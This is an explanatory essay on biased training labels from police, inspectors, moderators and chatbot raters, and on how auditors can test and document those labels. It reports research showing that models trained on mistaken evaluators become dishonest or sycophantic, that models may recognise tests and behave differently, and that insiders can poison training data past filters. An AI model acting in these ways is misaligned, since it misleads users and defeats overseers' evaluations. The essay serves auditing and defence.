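Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, asked whether a cleverer feedback scheme could guarantee an honest model. They drew the training situation as a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some variables describe the world, one is the model's answer and one is its reward. In their example, a model reads a weather report and answers questions. Sunshine affects the measurements in the report, but the developers can't measure it directly. They therefore can't base the reward on it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

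Let Y be the fact in question, o what the model observes, and D its answer. A *truthful* answer equals Y. An *honest* answer is the model's own best guess,

D = the value y with the highest P_A(Y = y | o),

where P_A stands for the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. A referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. The two coincide for a sufficiently capable model that has enough information to settle the question.

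An evaluator with its own best guess, E, gives a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. It makes a *learnable mistake* if, given o, the most likely value of E differs from the most likely value of Y.

Suppose a kitchen's file implies a 30% chance of a violation, but inspectors convict 70% of kitchens with such a file. Answering "violation" then scores 0.7 on average and answering "clean" scores 0.3, so "violation" scores higher even though the model's best guess is "clean". If the inspectors had instead recorded the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, they would convict 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of such kitchens. "Clean" would then score 0.66 on average, so the honest answer would still score higher.

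The first theorem generalises this example. A model is "robustly capable" if it finds the best-scoring answers under any change in its circumstances. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is dishonest and gives the answer the evaluator would give. A single dishonest answer is enough to make a model dishonest under the definition used, and the theorem doesn't estimate how many such answers to expect.

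The second theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A model that aims for the truth then gets the same training score as one that aims for the evaluator's verdict, as in the first three vault cases. If the training method is "indifferent", meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any model that scores perfectly, it may produce the one that aims for the verdict.

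The proofs assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question is about the value of one of those variables, and that the model never misperceives its inputs. The first theorem also assumes that the model's answer affects its reward only directly, not by changing the world. Some of these assumptions favor the developers. For instance, Friedl and colleagues note that their evaluator understands how the world works, and that honesty would be difficult even to define for a model whose concepts were quite different from ours.

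The "impossibility" in the title refers to being certain that a model is honest. Under the second theorem, honest models could still be the usual outcome, perhaps because reporting the truth is simpler than simulating a grader. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use more than the model's behaviour, such as feedback based on its internal activity, which the researchers suggest as future work.

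According to the first theorem, a student with unlimited data would copy its teacher perfectly, including its errors. In OpenAI's experiments, however, the largest students copied fewer errors than the smaller ones. Those students had little data, and their teacher's errors were hard to predict. Decades of records from a police department with stable habits are probably closer to the theorem's conditions.

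### Telling the model who is grading

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make use of bad feedback by describing it to the model. Each training example comes with a note about the evaluator's standards or weaknesses. When people later use the model, the note describes a better evaluator than any described in training. They hope the model has learned how answers depend on the evaluator and can extend that pattern to the new evaluator.

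In the first experiment, researchers trained three copies of a version of Meta's Llama on articles written to fit one of four political profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They gave one copy the correct profile with each article, a second no profiles, and a third shuffled profiles. They then asked for "unbiased" writing on 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair approaching a topic from two opposing sides.

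In the second experiment, a version of Alibaba's Qwen judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. The reward simulated a grader who likes agreement. Correcting a wrong sum earned 1 point and agreeing with it earned s points, so agreeing earned more than correcting it whenever s was above 1. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the note gave its value. In the final test, the note described a grader who gave no credit for false agreement, a level outside the training range.

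| Training | Even-handed replies | Agreed with a wrong sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct notes | 64.8% | 21.6% |
| Shuffled notes | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| No notes | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| Original model, without this training | 82.0% | 47.4% |

The shuffled notes made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the content of the correct notes, not the extra text. But on political writing, the method undid less than half of the damage from the biased articles, and a developer would have done better not to train on those articles. The automated judge and the writer of the articles also came from the same model family, which may have influenced the scores. The average for sums combines six training runs that worked well with three that left the model as sycophantic as before.

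Both experiments also gave the model a range of evaluators to learn from. The political profiles leaned both ways, so an unbiased evaluator fell between examples the model had seen. Some of the graders of sums gained more by being honest. xAI's tutors, by contrast, had instructions that reportedly listed only one side's faults. Extending a pattern to a neutral evaluator is much harder when all the examples lean the same way. Someone also has to write an accurate note about each label, which an interested enforcer may be unable or unwilling to do.

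### Where an enforcer differs from an experimenter

The most encouraging results depend on a student model that has already learned a lot from other data. GPT-4 could outperform its weak teacher because it had been trained on a vast amount of text before it was given the teacher's labels. A language model that moderates posts has the same advantage. But the program that forecast crime in Oakland had only police records, and a model that scores tax returns has little beyond the returns and the audit results. Such models have no earlier knowledge of crime or tax evasion that a probe could find or a confidence term could bring out.

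Experimenters also choose errors that they can describe in one line. Bob's mistakes follow a single rule per dataset, and his name signals when to expect them. An enforcer's labels combine the effects of its selection policy, verdict rule and objective, all of which may change over the years. That could make its errors harder for a model to copy, which would help. But enforcement data often include the enforcer's earlier decisions as features. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests is in a similar position to the student whose questions came with the teacher's verdict attached.

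A bias that affects every label is the hardest kind to reproduce in a laboratory. Mallen and colleagues could train their probes on Alice's prompts, where the labels were right. If an inspectorate keeps its fines, every verdict it has recorded comes from an office with a stake in the result. That stake may vary with the address, the size of the business, its past record and every other column in the file. There may be no group of cases in which the label and the truth are known to agree, and so no reliable data for training a probe or a filter.

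An enforcer's interest also changes which labels are wrong. A weak model or a tired rater mostly fails on difficult questions, so several of these methods begin with easy ones, assuming those labels are correct. But an interested enforcer can know the right answer and record a different one. For example, the question of what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989 is easy, but a Chinese company has a legal reason to approve the wrong answer. A developer who kept only the easy questions could therefore end up with the labels that the enforcer cared most about.

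## How to test a set of labels for the enforcer's policy

Unlike an experimenter who planted the errors, an auditor of police, tax or moderation records can't tell from the records alone which labels are wrong, because quite different policies can produce the same records. Every useful test therefore adds information the records lack, such as new judgements of old cases or the name of the official who handled each one.

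### Blind relabelling

The most direct test is to draw a random sample of cases, including ones the enforcer never checked, and have people with no stake in the outcome judge them. They should not see the enforcer's verdict or any sign of whether it checked the case.

Suppose they find 60 violations among 1,000 randomly drawn unchecked cases. The estimated rate is 6%. For a share p in a sample of n cases, the 95% margin of error is

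1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 points, so the true rate probably lies between 4.5% and 7.5%. If the enforcer left 90,000 cases unchecked, about 5,400 of them contain violations, give or take 1,300. A developer who labelled all 90,000 as clean got those wrong.

The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the file size, so 1,000 cases would work just as well for nine million records. Comparing groups takes more cases. With 500 from each of two districts and rates of 4% and 8%, the difference is 4 points, give or take 2.9. Very rare violations are even harder to measure. If the relabellers find none in 1,000 cases, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 270 of the 90,000.

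The sample should also include checked cases, because they reveal the verdict rule. If inspectors convicted 40 of 400 people whom the relabellers consider innocent, the inspectors' rate of false convictions is about 10%, provided the relabellers are right.

Relabellers make mistakes too, and small error rates matter a lot when violations are rare. If s is the share of guilty cases they catch and f the share of innocent cases they wrongly convict, then

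true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f).

If s is 80% and f is 3%, an observed rate of 6% implies a true rate of 3.9%, and nearly half of the 60 cases labeled as violations are false positives. The auditor can estimate s and f by mixing in cases with known answers.

The auditor can examine the enforcement objective by asking half of the relabellers whether a kitchen breaks the inspectorate's written rules and the other half whether it is likely to make customers ill. A large gap between the two groups' rates of yes answers means that the rules differ from the stated target, even if the inspectors apply the rules perfectly.

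Relabelling works best when the evidence survives. A relabeller can reread a post a year later, but can't see a kitchen as it was on the day of the inspection, and the inspector's notes may leave things out. In such cases the auditor needs new checks like those in the IRS's random audit programme, but done by people from outside the agency.

### Officials who receive similar cases

One inspector might have checked a kitchen that another left alone. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses such differences to limit what the missing outcomes could be. The auditor needs to know who handled each case, whether they checked it and what they found. Cases must also reach the officials by chance, at least among cases with the same recorded features. The official's identity is then an *instrumental variable*, which means that it affects whether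 a label exists but is unrelated to guilt.

In this made-up example, three inspectors each receive 1,000 kitchens at random, and all their verdicts are correct.

| Inspector | Kitchens checked | Violations found | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 300 | 60 | 6% | 76% |
| Brown | 800 | 90 | 9% | 29% |
| Clark | 600 | 120 | 12% | 52% |

Each group's rate is lowest if every unchecked kitchen is clean and highest if every one has a violation. The three groups were formed at random, so they should have the same true rate, apart from sampling error. That rate has to fall within all three ranges, which puts it between 12% and 29%. The lower limit comes from Clark's skill at picking kitchens to check, and the upper limit comes from Brown's thoroughness. Chen and colleagues extend limits of this kind to labels with more than two categories.

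The ranges can also reveal a false assumption. If Clark had found 300 violations, the lower limit would be 30%, above Brown's maximum of 29%. That would mean either that the kitchens were not comparable or that the inspectors judged them by different rules.

Under a further assumption, Chen and colleagues get an exact figure instead of a range. If Y is 1 for a violation, C is 1 for a check and Z identifies the inspector, then

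P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(C × Y, Z | X) ÷ Cov(C, Z | X).

With two inspectors, the formula divides the difference in violations found by the difference in checks. For Adams and Brown it gives 30 ÷ 500, or 6%, which can't be right, because Brown alone found violations in 9% of kitchens. If Brown checks every kitchen that Adams would have checked, the formula gives the violation rate among the extra 500. That rate equals the overall rate only if those kitchens are typical, but Adams has presumably already picked out the most suspicious ones. Chen and colleagues themselves call the assumptions behind the exact answer overly strong.

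Even the ranges depend on random assignment, which many agencies don't use. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) that staff on a child-abuse hotline may get different calls at night and at weekends. The method also can't expose a habit that all the inspectors share. If nobody visits restaurants owned by the mayor's friends, the violation rate at those restaurants could be anything from 0% to 100%.

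### Hit rates and the marginal case

The *hit rate* is the share of checks that find a violation. As in the earlier example of pedestrian searches, searching a group on weaker grounds lowers its hit rate, so a low rate suggests bias. The test needs only the number of searches and finds in each group, but it can miss real bias or indicate bias where there is none, as the example of three invented groups shows.

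| Group | Searches on strong suspicion (80% carry contraband) | Searches on weak suspicion | Hit rate | Chance of a find in the weakest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100, of whom 20% carry | 50% | 20% |
| B | 20 | 180, of whom 20% carry | 26% | 20% |
| C | 120 | 80, of whom 5% carry | 50% | 5% |

Officers apply the same standard to A and B, searching anyone with at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband. The hit rate is lower in B only because B contains fewer obvious suspects. In C, officers search people on much weaker grounds, but C contains more obvious suspects, which brings the hit rate back up to 50%.

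Bias shows in the *marginal* case, the person whom officers only just decided to search. Average hit rates would be enough if every search were equally likely to find contraband, for instance because people in heavily searched groups had learned to stop carrying it. Otherwise the auditor has to isolate the marginal cases, and differences in leniency between officials can help. Adams's checks had a hit rate of 20% and Brown's about 11%, but the rate for the extra kitchens that Brown checked was 6%. An auditor who calculated the rate for these extra checks separately for each group would come much closer to comparing the standards officials apply.

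Hit rates also depend on honest records. An officer who logs only successful searches will have a hit rate of 100%. A department that searches only for cannabis can also apply the same standard to every group while ignoring more serious offences.

### Outside outcomes

An auditor can use an outside outcome to test the model itself. The auditor uses the model to score people whom the enforcer never checked, groups them by score, and measures how common the outcome is in each group. If the model has learned the stated target, the outcome should be more common in groups with higher scores.

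The heart models that Schubert and colleagues tested show why an auditor should look at the bands as well as a summary score. With a model trained to recognise blocked arteries, the share of untested patients who had a major cardiac event rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of scores to 30.5% in the highest. With the model trained on unstable angina, that share fell from 34.3% to 5.7%.

A third model, trained on several forms of the disease together, had an AUROC of 0.517, barely better than guessing, because events were common at both ends of its scale. It had probably learned the real signs of a heart attack along with a misleading pattern from how doctors choose patients for testing.

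The test works better on people the enforcer didn't check, because enforcement can change the outcome. If doctors find a blocked artery, they treat the patient, which may prevent the event that would have proved the model right. The outcome must also be independent of the enforcer in practice. Convictions come from courts, but they rest largely on evidence that police collected. Allegheny's hospital check used a more independent source.

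### What raters rewarded

Preference data usually leave out the raters' reasons. An auditor can have outsiders relabel the pairs of answers, and can also try to infer from the raters' choices what they rewarded.

*Inverse constitutional AI* turns the choices into written principles. It reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles and a language model applies them. A language model reads a sample of pairs and proposes principles that would explain the choices, such as "Select the response that uses bullet points for clarity". A model then applies each principle to each pair and records which answer fits it better, or that the principle doesn't apply. A program keeps the principles whose results best match the raters' choices, and the auditor tests whether the resulting list predicts choices that weren't used to produce it.

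In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran this method with six language models on three public datasets. They also tried a refined version that discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples where they fail. The table shows average scores on new pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| | Original method | Refined method |
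|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted when a language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Choices predicted when the principles vote and the majority wins | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Pairs on which these two procedures agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Even the refined method leaves about a third of the choices unexplained. With the original method, majority voting scored 69.5% on the pairs used to select the principles, nine points higher than on new pairs, so some of the principles had fitted chance patterns in the sample.

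The last row is a greater problem for an auditor because verdicts based on the same list differ on more than a fifth of pairs depending on who applies it. The list alone therefore does not specify the raters' rule. Models also interpret individual principles differently. When two models both considered one of the original principles applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. When the same model was asked twice, its judgments matched 80.5% of the time.

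Quite different lists of principles can predict choices about equally well. On the PRISM dataset, a list from a DeepSeek model predicted 65.7% of new choices and one from GPT-4o-mini predicted 66.0%. DeepSeek's list rewarded understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's rewarded inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were close, so it shows only that such ties occur. But they also changed the rule for selecting principles across all 18 combinations of model and dataset. The new lists were much more repetitive, yet average accuracy with a language model as judge changed by only 0.4 points.

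This method could easily miss a company's interest in its own reputation. Suppose 1% of pairs concern criticism of the company, and raters chose the kinder answer in 75% of them. A principle about the company could affect predictions for at most 1% of pairs, so leaving it out would hardly lower the score. The refined method also drops principles that apply to too few of the sampled pairs, with a cutoff of 2% to 4%. An auditor who suspects such an interest should write the principle down, pull out every pair it applies to and count how often raters chose the kinder answer. With 100 such pairs, a rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. Raters may prefer gentle answers in general, so the auditor should make the same count for pairs about other companies.

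### Where principles conflict

An auditor can measure how raters use their discretion by starting from a known list of principles instead of looking for unknown ones. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, took 21 principles that a project had collected from the public and asked GPT-4o which answer each one favoured. They did this for two sets of human preference data, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF.

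The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. For any two conflicting principles, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the rater sided with each, then used the counts to rank the principles, as chess ratings rank players. Anthropic's raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness, obedience or free speech, which fits data about avoiding harm. An auditor could add "protect the company's reputation" to the list and count how often raters side with it over "be accurate".

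Raters also chose against the principles when no principles conflicted, in 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the Peking data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the raters had never seen the list of principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Some of the disagreement may also come from how GPT-4o applied the principles. When GPT-4o acted as the rater, its choices contradicted its own labels based on the principles in less than 1% of pairs in Anthropic's data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices contradicted those labels in 9.3% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3's in 15.6%.

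Reward models trained on the ratings ranked the principles much as the raters had. On Anthropic's data, one based on Llama reversed the raters' order for only 14.3% of pairs of principles. But the Llama assistant that the researchers trained with reward models reversed 71.2%, about the same as before that training. Evidence about the ratings, or even the reward model, is therefore not enough to show how the assistant will behave.

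### Features of chosen and rejected answers

A third approach finds candidate principles in the data, so nobody has to guess them in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many recurring features, some of which match recognisable ideas such as formality. They test which features appear significantly more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Each such feature is a hypothesis about what a model would learn from the data.

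This method showed that training on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, made a model easier to talk out of its safety rules.

To test ways of correcting such effects, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance in 5% of the prompts at two stages of a Llama model's training, which was enough to teach the model each trait. They could then suppress the trait, for example by subtracting a multiple of the feature's score from the reward. Deleting the parts of the data that expressed the trait was less reliable for broad traits, and a general tendency to go easy on the company is probably one.

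If a feature differs between chosen and rejected answers, that doesn't prove that raters cared about it. Polite answers may win because they are also accurate. If an auditor tests 10,000 features at a 5% significance threshold, about 500 would appear to differ by chance alone, so the threshold has to be stricter. Training a model with and without the suspected feature is slower but gives much firmer evidence.

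### Corrections that can backfire

After an auditor finds a problem, a developer may hope to correct the labels statistically. One method, mentioned earlier, uses officials' decisions as labels wherever the officials agree. Usually only one official sees each case, so De-Arteaga and colleagues infer agreement by training a model to predict the decisions and picking out cases where the predicted probability of one decision is, say, at least 95%. They then give each official's past cases slightly more weight in turn to see how the predictions change, and set aside those that depend on only one or a few officials.

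Replacing the original label with the officials' decision in the selected cases provably improves the labels on average if the decision matches the real target at least as often as the original label does. If it matches less often, the replacement makes the labels worse. In child-protection data, the method did better at identifying high-risk cases that a model trained on removals had missed.

Meeting this condition doesn't make the correction safe. Suppose inspectors skip 97% of kitchens in one neighbourhood, and blind relabelling finds violations in 6% of kitchens there and 4% elsewhere. The method marks the skipped kitchens as clean. Those labels are right 94% of the time, yet a model trained on them will rate the worse neighbourhood as the safest. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the records can't show whether inspectors agree because of expertise or a shared bias. Weaker biases do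 less harm. If officers search one group 60% of the time and another 30%, their decisions about both groups are too inconsistent for the method to copy.

*Expectation-maximisation* fills the blanks with estimates instead. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, designed a version for data in which hospitals test some groups less than others and record untested patients as healthy. It begins with one model of the disease, trained on tested patients, and another that predicts who gets a test. It then alternates between two steps:

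1. Give each untested patient the disease model's current estimate as a provisional label.
2. Retrain the disease model on all the labels, with a penalty that lowers its estimates for untested patients who had a high chance of a test.

The penalty offsets the extra cases recorded in heavily tested groups. In one set of simulations, this method had a median AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. Training only on tested patients had a higher median, 0.815, but left larger differences in accuracy between groups. When very few patients were tested, every method corrected the bias poorly.

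Chang and Wiens assume that tested and untested patients with the same recorded features are equally likely to have the disease. An unrecorded hunch breaks this assumption, and the method can then extend the error to people who were never checked. In the two-district example, inspectors in North checked 400 people at random and found violations in 10%, while inspectors in South followed a hunch and found violations in 20% of the 100 people they checked. The method starts by giving South's 900 unchecked residents a risk of 20%, which implies 180 violators when there are only 80. Repeating the two steps until the estimates settle gives about 29% for South and 17% for North. Both estimates are too high, partly because the method counts recorded violations twice, and South still looks much worse although the districts are identical.

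### When reweighting does not help

A more familiar correction gives extra weight to checked cases that resemble unchecked ones. If cases with given features have a chance e of being checked, each checked case with those features gets a weight of (1 − e) ÷ e. In South, the inspectors checked one resident in ten, and the 20 violators and 80 innocent people they checked have the same recorded features. Each therefore gets a weight of 9, and the estimated violation rate stays at 20%.

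Schubert and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation of heart testing. The simulated doctors chose which patients to test partly on a clinical sign that the model was not given. Each of ten runs used 30,000 patients to train the model and 30,000 to evaluate it, and the table gives the average AUROC among untested patients.

| Training method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 |
| Weights based on recorded features | 0.378 |
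| Weights that also use the hidden sign | 0.638 |
| No weights, trained only on disease that shows in the recorded features | 0.638 |

Weights based on recorded features left the ranking worse than chance. Weights that took account of the hidden sign restored it, so if an agency made its officials write down why they chose each case, a later developer could use those reasons to set the weights. If nobody recorded the reasons, the developer can instead drop the kinds of violation that the features can't reveal, as in the last row, provided the labels distinguish them from the others.

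When a model decides which cases get a label, there is another problem besides the hidden sign. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (October 2026), a lender approves everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, sees whether they repay, and retrains its model on those cases. Applicants in this setting can change in response to the model, but retraining can fail even if they don't.

The proof uses a simple case in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten are of a type that the current model refuses. The model has one adjustable number, which raises the score of one type by as much as it lowers the score of the other. Training on every applicant's outcome would set this number to zero, and the lender would approve both types. But the lender sees outcomes only for the approved type, all of whom repay, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum. The model then gives the refused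 type the lowest score it can, even though all of them would have repaid.

Weighting cannot correct this, because the refused type has no labelled cases to weight. In lending simulations, a standard correction that combines weights with predicted outcomes became unstable and ended with very high losses. A version of Chang and Wiens's method also ended further from the right model than the researchers' own approach, which sets upper and lower limits on how likely each refused applicant is to repay.

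Those limits depend on how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, and a lender with a fixed cut-off can't learn this from approved loans alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants whom the lender accepted at random.

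## How to establish where labels came from

Many tests for an enforcer's policy need facts that a training table rarely contains, such as which official handled a case and why anyone looked at it. *Label provenance* is the record of who made a label, what instructions they had, which cases it came from and what was changed later. With this record, an auditor can look up much of what they would otherwise have to infer from statistical tests.

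### What to record for each label

The table gives provenance records for two invented labels. One is a platform's decision on a comment, and the other is a rating of two chatbot answers.

| Field | Question it answers | Moderation decision | Chatbot rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | What did the labeller see? | A comment and the four above it, as they stood on 3 March | A request to summarise a news story critical of the company, with answers A and B |
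| Reason for selection | Why did anyone look at this case? | A word filter flagged it; no user had complained | Drawn by lot, at a rate of 1 in 200, from conversations about the company |
| Labeller | Who judged it, and who employs them? | Moderator 212, employed by a contractor | Rater 87, employed by a contractor |
| Instructions | Which rules did they follow? | Harassment policy, version 12 | Rating manual, version 7 |
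| Original verdict | What did they decide? | Remove | B is better |
| Overrides and appeals | Who changed the verdict, and why? | The author appealed; a platform employee restored the comment on 9 March | A company employee changed it to "A is better" because "B is unfair to us" |
| Weight in training | How much does the label count? | 1, as an acceptable comment | 3, the company's usual weight for ratings its staff have reviewed |

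An ordinary training table would contain only "acceptable" for the comment and "A is better" for the pair of answers. Nobody could tell from the table that the company had reversed its rater's judgment and then tripled the weight of the result. The reversal may have been justified, since B may have been unfair. An auditor would have to collect all the overrides and check whether staff corrected harsh answers about their own company more often than harsh answers about its competitors.

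The instructions field must link to the full text of the version used, because a version number is useless once the company has deleted the manual. xAI could use this field to count how many of Grok's ratings followed the instructions about "woke ideology".

The enforcer also has to log the checks that found nothing and count the cases it never checked. Otherwise, the data will be missing searches like the one of Alek Schott's car, which found nothing. The enforcer needs to log changes to case numbers too. In the dispute over the fraud-detection model, such a log would have shown who gave 17 cases a second number, and when.

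### From datasheets to single labels

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets for electronic components. In it, the dataset's makers would explain why they created the dataset, who paid for it, how they collected and labelled the data, and which uses it suits. In the same year, Bender and Friedman proposed "data statements" for collections of text. These describe who wrote the text and who annotated it, including the annotators' native language and relevant training. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) added questions about how a dataset's makers worded the task, chose and paid the annotators, and dealt with disagreement among them.

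All of these are prose documents, which software can't easily check. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, records such facts in machine-readable fields, and an extension adds fields for the annotation process and the annotators. Documentation habits have changed more slowly. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. A site that omits a one-line licence is unlikely to have kept the labelling manual.

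A datasheet also describes a dataset as a whole. Even if it accurately records that contractors labelled the data under the company's guidelines, an auditor may have no way to tell from it which ratings staff reversed.

Preference data often lack even that much documentation. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, note that most developers of leading models don't disclose their preference pairs. For five open datasets, they scored both answers in each pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of pairs. A disagreement could mean that the label was careless, that the two answers were nearly identical or that the reward model was wrong. The rater's reasons would help to distinguish these cases, but most of the pairs don't include them.

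Djuhera and colleagues then selected the better pairs from all five datasets. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than the best of the five, and training on it gave better results on key benchmarks. But dropping pairs because a reward model ranks the responses differently also introduces that model's preferences into the data, so the provenance record should include the filter.

### Making later changes visible

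A provenance record is of little use if the enforcer can quietly rewrite it after a complaint. A *hash function* makes this detectable. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

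h_t = H(h_(t−1), record_t),

where H is the hash function and h_t is the hash of entry t.

Suppose a platform has logged 1,000 decisions and someone changes number 500 from "keep" to "remove". This changes h_500 and every later hash up to h_1000. If the platform sent h_1000 to a regulator the day before, the regulator can recalculate the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches the one it received. Without that outside copy, the platform could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change. To correct an honest mistake, the platform leaves entry 500 alone and adds entry 1,001, recording the correction and the reason for it. Such a log is *append-only*.

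A *digital signature* adds evidence of who labelled each entry. The moderator signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify the signature. If the platform holds its moderators' secret keys, it can sign in their names.

Web browsers use public logs of this kind, called Certificate Transparency logs, to catch false certificates for websites. Those logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so someone can check one entry among a million with about 20 hashes. With a similar log, someone whose comment was removed could confirm, without seeing anyone else's case, that the platform had recorded the removal. The platform would have to mix a random number into each record before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a record as short as "remove" by trying the possibilities.

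Nobody can find omissions by reading the log alone. Receipts would help with some of them. If police gave a driver a receipt for a search that found nothing, the driver could later check that the search was in the log. But receipts wouldn't help with a kitchen that inspectors never visited, because nobody would have been given one.

A genuine signature on a biased label proves only who made the label or, strictly, who had the signing key. Suppose an officer stops a car on a tip from the Border Patrol but records a dangling air freshener as the reason. If the officer signs that record, the log will preserve the false reason. An inspector who convicts innocent people can likewise sign every verdict. The signature does stop the officer or inspector from later denying what they recorded, which makes it easier to compare their records with other evidence.

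### Which labels trained the model

A company could keep a spotless log and train its model on a different file. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which introduces the idea of a "proof of training data". In outline, it works like this:

1. The company commits to its data, its training code and the source of any randomness, for instance by handing over their hashes.
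2. During training, it saves copies of the model's internal numbers, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.
3. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the checkpoint that the company saved.

The verifier can also use a test that takes less compute. Models briefly memorise the examples they were just trained on, so a checkpoint should predict the most recent ones unusually well. If it doesn't, the company probably trained on something else.

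Suppose training has 200 intervals and the verifier repeats 10 of them, chosen at random. If the company used different labels in 40 intervals, the verifier has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of those. If the company used different labels in only one, the chance is 5%. This is a serious weakness, because small changes can have large effects. In the experiments on DeepSeek's R1, adding ten censored replies to 1,000 training examples made another model censor most of its answers about Taiwan.

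Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that training the same model twice doesn't give exactly the same result, so auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. They add that saving everything needed to trace each step would take an enormous amount of storage.

A successful proof shows which file of labels the model was trained on and, through the training code, how much weight each label had. If those labels are biased, the proof shows that the company trained its model on biased labels.

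### Insiders who alter the data

*AI Integrity* is mainly about spies and saboteurs, but many of its defences apply to any enforcer that might adjust its own labels. Companies get most of their ratings and example replies from private sources, so tampering with them usually requires inside access. (Users' thumbs-up clicks are an exception, since outsiders can coordinate them.) Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this material less carefully than web text, because they expect attacks from outside.

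They are especially worried about executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Junior engineers are also a risk because they handle the data directly and attract less attention.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve any change to a dataset, keeping data on storage that nobody can overwrite, and logging every filter and transformation. They also recommend that the company periodically recalculate the hashes and ask outside suppliers for a record of everyone who has handled their data. They concede that many of these measures slow the work down, which is one reason companies don't adopt them.

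In the invented chatbot rating, an approval rule would have required a second person to agree that answer B was unfair. This would help if the first employee acted alone, but it would do little if both reported to the same executive or followed a manual that required them to protect the company. *AI Integrity* defines the problem as "secret or unauthorized modifications", which excludes an instruction from management because it is neither secret within the company nor unauthorised. The defences can keep a company's labels as its management wants them, but outsiders still need to see the manual to know what management asked for.

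### What the data can show that the model can't

Testing a finished model shows only how it responds to the prompts that testers try. If one prompt in 100,000 brings out a certain behaviour, 10,000 random prompts have about a 10% chance of finding it. The examples that taught the behaviour may be easy to find in the training data, along with the name of whoever added them. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason to examine more than the final version.

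Researchers can also use data to distinguish between causes that produce the same answers. For example, Grok's political answers could come from its tutors' ratings, its system prompt or its source text, and examining the ratings would help to establish which.

Banerjee and Aarne think a consistent political slant is fairly easy to find by asking a model many questions on sensitive subjects. They are probably right about a slant that appears everywhere. As the study of dull jobs in Claude's career advice showed, a company's leniency towards itself can be harder to notice, because each answer may be accurate.

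An auditor who reads the data can still miss harmful examples. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which a language model failed to filter out the altered examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They calculate that a filter that catches 99.9% of harmful text could still let through enough to compromise a very large model if harmful text made up 0.00029% of the training data. Provenance helps because an auditor can ask who added an example without first recognising what is wrong with it.

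### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the closest thing to a legal duty to keep such records. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used to decide on welfare benefits and some used by police. Providers must have procedures for managing information about where their data came from and how people labelled them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and look for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. The duty to state assumptions relates to the gap between label and stated target, and the duty to look for biases relates to the feedback loop in predictive policing.

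An annex to the Act requires technical documentation of where the data came from, how the provider selected them, and the "labelling procedures". A regulator could reasonably ask for the labelling manual under that heading, although the Act doesn't mention labelling instructions or require a record for each label. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and, where necessary, the training data, but the public can't.

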